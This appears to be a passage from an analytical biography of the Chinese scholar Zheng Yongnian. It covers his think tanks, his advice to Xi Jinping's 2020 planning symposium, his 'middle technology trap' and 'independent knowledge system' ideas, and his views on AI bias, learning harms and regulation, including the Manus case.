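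IPP is much older, having opened in January 2012, when Zheng was still directing the EAI in Singapore. IPP names the businessman Mo Daoming as its founder and Zheng as its present head. Mo studied at South China University of Technology, and a 2015 profile by the university's alumni association describes him as chairman of IPP's council and a member of the province's political consultative conference, an official advisory body. In 2011 Mo and his wife gave the university 65 million yuan, then its largest single gift. The timing suggests that some of it paid for IPP, but the profile doesn't mention a connection. IPP has since won public research money too. Its chronology includes a major Ministry of Education grant in 2014 for a study of think tanks, and six projects under the National Social Science Fund between 2017 and 2022.

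IPP had held eleven international conferences by 2024 and has published seven books in a series on Chinese public policy. It also has official duties. IPP says the Foreign Ministry recognised it as a key research partner in 2022. In 2023 the propaganda department of Guangdong's Party committee set up a research base at IPP for "external communication", which means presenting China to foreigners. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, the agency in charge of internet censorship, designated IPP for two years of cooperation on public opinion.

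IPP also makes the boldest claim of influence, that it proposed a "Pan-Pearl River Delta" economic zone that became the Greater Bay Area policy in 2018. IPP may well have contributed to the discussion, but it did not invent the idea. Guangdong, eight other provinces, Hong Kong and Macao had signed a Pan-Pearl River Delta cooperation agreement in 2004, eight years before IPP opened. A 2022 article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* traces the term "Greater Bay Area" to a central government document of 2015 and its status as a national strategy to 2017. Xinhua, the state news agency, called the plan an updated version of earlier regional initiatives.

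### Zheng's test of a think tank

Zheng set out his standard for such institutes in a September 2025 interview with the South China Morning Post, which the newsletter Sinification reprinted in *Sinicising AI*. He divided Chinese think tanks roughly into those that justify whatever the government asks them to look at and those that condemn everything it does. He accepted that both will exist but called neither a true think tank, because a true one serves the national interest and must be able to tell the government that a policy is unsound. He said a Hong Kong think tank that served the chief executive personally could be a problem, whereas one that served Hong Kong would be good. He thought the Rand Corporation, an American research organisation, did this best.

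His institutes describe themselves in similar terms. CUHK-Shenzhen's *The Institute for International Affairs* commits the University IIA to "independence and freedom of academic enquiry" and also to advising central and local government. The two aims are compatible under Zheng's test. Rand gets most of its money from the American government, so public funding alone does not disqualify the IIAs.

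Some titles from 2022 suggest that the institutes do sometimes tell officials they are wrong. A report on how to adjust Covid policy implies that it needed adjusting, and another, on controlling the epidemic at the lowest cost, implies that the cost was too high. Both appeared while zero-Covid was still official policy. Other work is closer to justifying policy. One of the IIAs' ten research projects was on the Party's "ruling discourse narrative", and a propaganda department set up a research base at IPP, which it would not have done to seek criticism of its policies. The IIAs also worked on a plan for a cluster of think tanks in Qianhai, a subject on which they could hardly be neutral.

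The test has a weakness, because it leaves open who decides what the national interest is. American parties argue about this in public, and Rand publishes most of its unclassified research, so readers can see where its analysts disagree with the government. According to Zheng's own theory of the organizational emperor, no rival party in China can dispute the Party's answer. Chinese think tanks can criticize the means leaders choose, but they have much less room to question the leaders' aims. Confidentiality makes even their criticism of means hard to check. The IIAs could address much of this doubt by publishing their Covid reports from 2022, since the policy ended long ago.

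## Advice to officials and positions on technology and AI

Lynn White called Zheng, his former student, a "think-tank advisor to gov't". This could mean that a government appointed him to a post, commissioned a study from his institute or invited him to speak, or that officials read his newspaper columns. Zheng has worked mostly through his institutes' reports, meetings and the press. The Boao Forum for Asia credits him with one consultancy, for the United Nations, and mentions no post in the Chinese government.

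### The symposium of August 2020

On 24 August 2020 Xi Jinping chaired a symposium in Beijing to collect ideas for the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025). Sim and William Zheng reported that Zheng Yongnian was one of the nine scholars Xi gathered. Another was Justin Lin Yifu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, according to Peking University's *Bright Economic Prospect and Promising Theoretical Innovation* (2020).

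Zheng probably spoke. In the published text of his speech, Xi (2020) thanked the experts for the talks they had just given and said that others had sent their opinions in writing. He asked government departments to consider the advice but didn't name any scholar or credit anyone with an idea. The official English report, Xinhua's *Xi stresses long-term perspective in economic, social planning* (2020), covers Xi's remarks but not what the scholars told him.

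The main idea in Xi's speech was "dual circulation", which means relying chiefly on the domestic market while keeping foreign trade as a second source of growth. The Party's top leaders had introduced it on 14 May, before the meeting, according to The China Project's *Xi says China must develop domestic market and tech*, so the scholars were commenting on an existing strategy. Zheng later attributed it to the central government, in remarks quoted in Shenzhen Daily's *Global scholars discuss sustainable development at forum* (2022).

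Xi also consulted many other people. *Opinions collected for inclusion in key blueprint* (Xu, 2020) reports that he met the non-Communist parties and the national business federation the next day. On 11 September he held a similar symposium with scientists. Zheng's invitation shows that the leadership thought him worth hearing. Showing that he influenced the plan would require a proposal that he made before officials did and that then appeared in it.

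### Columns and forums

For many years Zheng wrote columns for the Hong Kong Economic Journal and for Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. *Zheng Yongnian on Openness, Market of ideas, and Scientific Innovation*, from Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, ranks him among China's highest-profile commentators and names openness to the world as one of his constant themes. In September 2022, a month before a Party congress and with China's borders still mostly closed by Covid rules, he published an article insisting there was no reason to change the opening-up policy. In *Zheng Yongnian highlights "no reason to change opening-up policy"*, the newsletter's editor wondered what had alarmed him; given how strongly he defended the policy, Zheng probably thought somebody wanted to abandon it.

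He can also make proposals in the press that an official could not. In the September 2025 interview that Sinification reprinted, he proposed opening some facilities on China's islands in the South China Sea to American ships. He argued that nobody could drive the United States out of the region and that its departure might bring chaos. The proposal goes well beyond Chinese policy, and Beijing has shown no sign of adopting it.

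At official forums he is usually more cautious. The China Development Forum, run by a research centre under China's cabinet, brings foreign executives together with Chinese officials. In May 2020 Zheng joined its online discussion with the columnists Thomas Friedman and Martin Wolf and warned that it was too early to talk about life after the pandemic. On 23 March 2026 he shared a panel with the heads of the bank UBS and the investment firm Apollo. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary, he blamed the imbalances in the world economy mainly on weak demand in developing countries, which he said were too poor to buy what they needed. He also said China was helping these countries develop as it had.

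American and European critics usually say that Chinese households consume too little of what China makes, so the country exports the rest. Its trade surplus in goods passed a trillion dollars in 2025. Poor countries do need to grow, but Zheng's answer left out low household consumption in China, the part of the problem that Beijing could most easily fix. By the standard he set for think tanks, his answer came close to justifying the government.

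### The middle technology trap

In his 2020 speech Xi complained that China's capacity for innovation was too weak for the kind of growth he wanted. In a 2023 article Zheng named this worry the "middle technology trap" and asked how China could avoid it. He developed the idea the next year with He Dongni.

Zheng and He (2024), in *Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area among world's bay areas*, define the middle-technology trap as a long stagnation in a country's technology that prevents industry from upgrading and eventually stops incomes from growing. "Middle" is relative in two ways. A once-advanced technology becomes middling when a better one replaces it, and a country is in the middle if others are ahead of it. They care more about the comparison between countries, because a country's position relative to others largely determines how well it can compete.

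Indermit Gill and Homi Kharas coined the better-known term "middle-income trap" at the World Bank in 2007. It describes countries whose wages are too high to compete with poor countries and whose industries are not inventive enough to compete with rich ones. That trap shows up in income figures, whereas Zheng's describes a possible cause, so a country could escape the middle-income trap and remain in Zheng's. In 2020 Lin expected China to pass the World Bank's high-income line by 2025, and it was just short of the line in 2024. Crossing it would not prove that China could make the most advanced chips or jet engines.

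Zheng and He want basic research, industry and finance to develop together because each depends on the others. Without basic research, companies can only improve what others have invented. Discoveries stay in the laboratory unless companies can use them, and new products often need years of investment before they earn anything. Their model is the United States after 1945, which they say built open systems for research talent, business and finance. They stress the American government's large role. It paid for research, bought many of the results and, through the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, let contractors keep the patents on publicly funded inventions.

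However, the American case fits the theory badly. By the 1920s the United States led the world in cars and several other industries, so after 1945 it was extending a lead in much of its economy. South Korea and Taiwan are better examples of escape, and they began by borrowing foreign technology under governments that protected domestic companies.

In China, Zheng and He give the leading role to the Greater Bay Area, together with the regions around Shanghai and Beijing. The Greater Bay Area's strength is manufacturing. Guangdong raised its spending on research and development from 2.61 per cent of its output in 2017 to 3.26 per cent in 2022, when companies spent 87 per cent of the total and universities only about 5 per cent. Guangdong had 11 of the 254 national key laboratories in academic disciplines, compared with 79 in Beijing. Hong Kong has good universities and plenty of capital, but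 Zheng and He found that its financial strength did little for innovation across the border.

They also complain that the area's cities promote the same industries and compete for the same companies. One of their remedies is a "super Temasek", named after Singapore's state investment company. It would pool the investment funds of the nine mainland cities, worth more than 840 billion yuan in 2022, with money from Hong Kong and Macao. They also want researchers, equipment and grants to cross the internal borders more easily.

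The second proposal is safer than the joint fund. Differences in tax, customs and audit rules plainly hinder joint research, and officials could remove them without having to choose which projects to back, as they would with the fund. In his own work on de facto federalism, Zheng credited much of China's growth to competition between local governments, which one large fund would weaken. A bad decision by the fund could also affect all eleven cities instead of wasting only one city's money.

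#### Objections to the idea

Some economists doubt that there is a middle-income trap. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers argued in 2014 that very fast growth rarely lasts, whatever a country's income, so a slowdown in a middle-income country needs no special explanation. Lin is optimistic because he thinks latecomers have the advantage of learning from the leaders, and according to Peking University he expected China to match American technology by 2050. Zheng thinks learning from others brings a country to middle income but may leave it there.

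China's record gives each of them some support. Its companies lead the world in batteries, solar panels and electric cars, all of which began as foreign technologies, but they remain well behind in the machines that make advanced chips. Because "middle" is relative, almost every country except the leader is in the middle in some industry. Zheng's term would be more useful if he applied it industry by industry and said how many years without progress count as a trap.

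#### American controls

Zheng and He write that Washington had put more than 1,300 Chinese companies on sanctions lists, including Shenzhen's Huawei, ZTE and drone maker DJI. They use the American phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few important technologies. They think the Greater Bay Area's cities could be the first to break through if they worked together.

Zheng still argues that China should stay open. In February 2026 he listed technological nationalism among the forces disrupting the movement of goods, capital and talent, according to Newsgd's *Asia-Pacific's future economic center taking shape in China's Greater Bay Area* (2026). That April he told Yang that China needed unilateral opening, inclusive multilateral cooperation, and rules and standards that matched those abroad.

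This is good advice for basic research, which depends on people and ideas that the controls only partly restrict, but it helps less with equipment. The Dutch government has never let ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, sell them to China, and lower Chinese barriers would not change that. China has to build such machines itself or wait for Western policy to change.

### The independent knowledge system

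Zheng sees a similar dependence in the social sciences. He wants China to build an "independent knowledge system", meaning social science whose concepts come from China's own practice instead of Western theory. Xi has promoted the phrase, and many Chinese universities have adopted it. Zheng's version is more open than most because he wants scholars to keep Western methods and drop only the concepts that don't fit. His model is the sociologist Fei Xiaotong, who used Western methods to study a Chinese village in the 1930s.

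His main example of a concept that doesn't fit China is "civil society", which he thinks implies opposition to the state. He prefers "active society" because, he says, state and society in China have no clear boundary. But many Western scholars use "civil society" for charities, clubs and churches that cooperate with governments. A new term would also need to cover Chinese groups that do oppose officials, such as the online campaigners in *Technological Empowerment*.

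Zheng is scornful of much of what is called independent knowledge. He told the South China Morning Post that some economics textbooks simply replace "Western" with "Chinese" in the title. In his 2025 book, *Reconstructing Chinese Knowledge in the AI Era*, he warns against too much ideology in research and calls for a "de-witching" of intellectual life, meaning an end to witch-hunts.

He was more diplomatic a week later in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, which published a dialogue with him on international relations theory on 22 September 2025. IPP (2025) reprinted the dialogue in its quarterly, along with a longer essay by Zheng that shares many of its passages. The dialogue keeps his argument but omits most of the essay's criticism of Chinese scholarship. In the essay he says that China has not yet produced any international relations theory of its own and that Western ideas have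 "colonised" Chinese minds. In the dialogue he says that Chinese scholars have produced increasingly mature work and that the copying of Western theory has greatly declined. He also praises Xi's diplomatic thought at length.

Zheng bases his own theory on geography. European states were roughly equal in strength, so they developed ideas of legal equality and the balance of power. The United States had only two land neighbours, both weaker, so it was free to lead other countries. China has many neighbours, so its rulers thought first about the frontier, then the surrounding region and only then the world. He sees American theories as justifications of American behaviour rather than general laws.

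This explains much of why countries worry about different things. But if theories mostly justify the countries they come from, readers abroad will suspect that a Chinese theory does the same. Zheng gives them some reason to when he says in the dialogue that China has never colonized any Southeast Asian country and has never intervened abroad on its own initiative. A theory built on Chinese practice has to include the Ming dynasty's annexation of Vietnam in 1407, which lasted twenty years, and China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979.

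Other Chinese scholars reject the project itself. Sinification notes that Yan Xuetong, who draws heavily on ancient Chinese thought, sees political vanity in the idea of a "China school", and that the economist Zhang Weiying attributes it to resentment. Zheng's openness to Western methods answers part of their criticism, but it is harder for him to show that practice leads to one set of concepts rather than another. In 2025 he said Shenzhen's bottom-up growth deserved its own theory, but in December 2026 he told Southcn, a Guangdong news site, that favourable policy was the most important reason for the city's success.

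### Artificial intelligence

Zheng thinks AI makes intellectual dependence worse. Because the most respected research is in English and uses Western theories, models that distil it repeat Western concepts. He says this is as true of China's DeepSeek as of ChatGPT. As more people rely on such models, their ideas become more alike. He wants Chinese scholars to produce better material for the models to learn from.

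Yan Tao and colleagues found evidence for part of this in 2024. They compared the answers of five OpenAI models with international surveys of values, and the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For most countries, the newer models came closer to local values when the researchers asked them to answer as someone from that country. This suggests the models had learned about other cultures but did not reflect them by default.

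DeepSeek is a harder case for Zheng. Its developers reported training DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model, on somewhat more Chinese text than English. Companies also adjust a model's behaviour after this initial training, and Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek's answers on Taiwan or the protests of 1989 are very different from ChatGPT's. Zheng could reply that censorship changes what a model will say about Taiwan without giving it a Chinese theory of society, and that Chinese academic writing is full of borrowed concepts. This is a fair reply, but it means the main problem is in the universities. More Chinese data, which would include the textbooks he dislikes, would not solve it.

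His second worry is "artificial ignorance". He says earlier industrial revolutions freed people from physical work, whereas AI frees them from mental work, and many may lose the ability to think. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested something close to this with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did much better during practice, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken alone than those who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Zheng is right about the danger, but it depends a good deal on how companies design their products and how schools use them.

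IPP may have published a machine translation of the interview without checking it. The Chinese version, in a quarterly that Zheng edits, turns "the American tech right" into American intellectual property, and a warning against opposing everything Western into one against opposing all Western food.

#### Regulation and Manus

Zheng places China between the United States and the European Union on regulation. The United States had no federal framework for AI when he spoke, and he thinks the European Union has stifled its companies. He would keep protections for workers and the environment but make it easier to put new technology to use. Otherwise, he argues, inventions will go to America, and Chinese companies will keep fighting over the same customers in the exhausting competition known as "involution".

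His example was Manus, a start-up with roots in Wuhan that makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, which Zheng blamed on Chinese overregulation. American rules probably mattered at least as much. Manus relied on Claude, a model that the American company Anthropic does not offer in China, and the US Treasury had asked questions about an American fund's investment in the start-up. Moving to Singapore could ease both problems, which looser Chinese rules would not have solved.

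Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus. The next month China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. Zheng could take the sale as proof that China was losing talent. The ministry's response fits *Market in State* better than it fits his advice, because the state intervened once a private company had become valuable.

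His positions on AI also conflict. If chatbots spread foreign concepts and weaken thinking, making them easier to introduce will quickly increase both effects, while he expects a Chinese knowledge system to take many people many years to build. He could avoid much of the conflict by distinguishing between uses of AI. There is a good case for quickly approving a program that finds faults in car parts, because it doesn't affect how people understand civil society. The case is weaker for a chatbot for schoolchildren, which could influence their ideas. In the interview, he discusses application in general without making this distinction.

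The case for stricter rules is strongest for powerful general-purpose models. The company that releases one gets the profit, while other people suffer much of the harm if criminals use it for fraud or patients follow its bad advice. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, and no regulator can recall a copy once it has spread, so rules made after the harm would come too late. Zheng's warning about lost innovation is still a reason to keep the rules narrow, because paperwork is harder for small companies to handle than for large ones.

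In the interview, Zheng worries about AI's effects on culture, the mind and the balance between nations. He does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI, or that it could help cause a catastrophe. On 15 September 2025, the day the interview appeared, Chinese officials released a new version of the country's AI safety framework, whose principles include preventing loss of control. In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published a report on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. At the China Development Forum in March 2026, other members of Zheng's panel discussed AI as a source of growth and investment, but the organisers' summary of his remarks doesn't mention AI.
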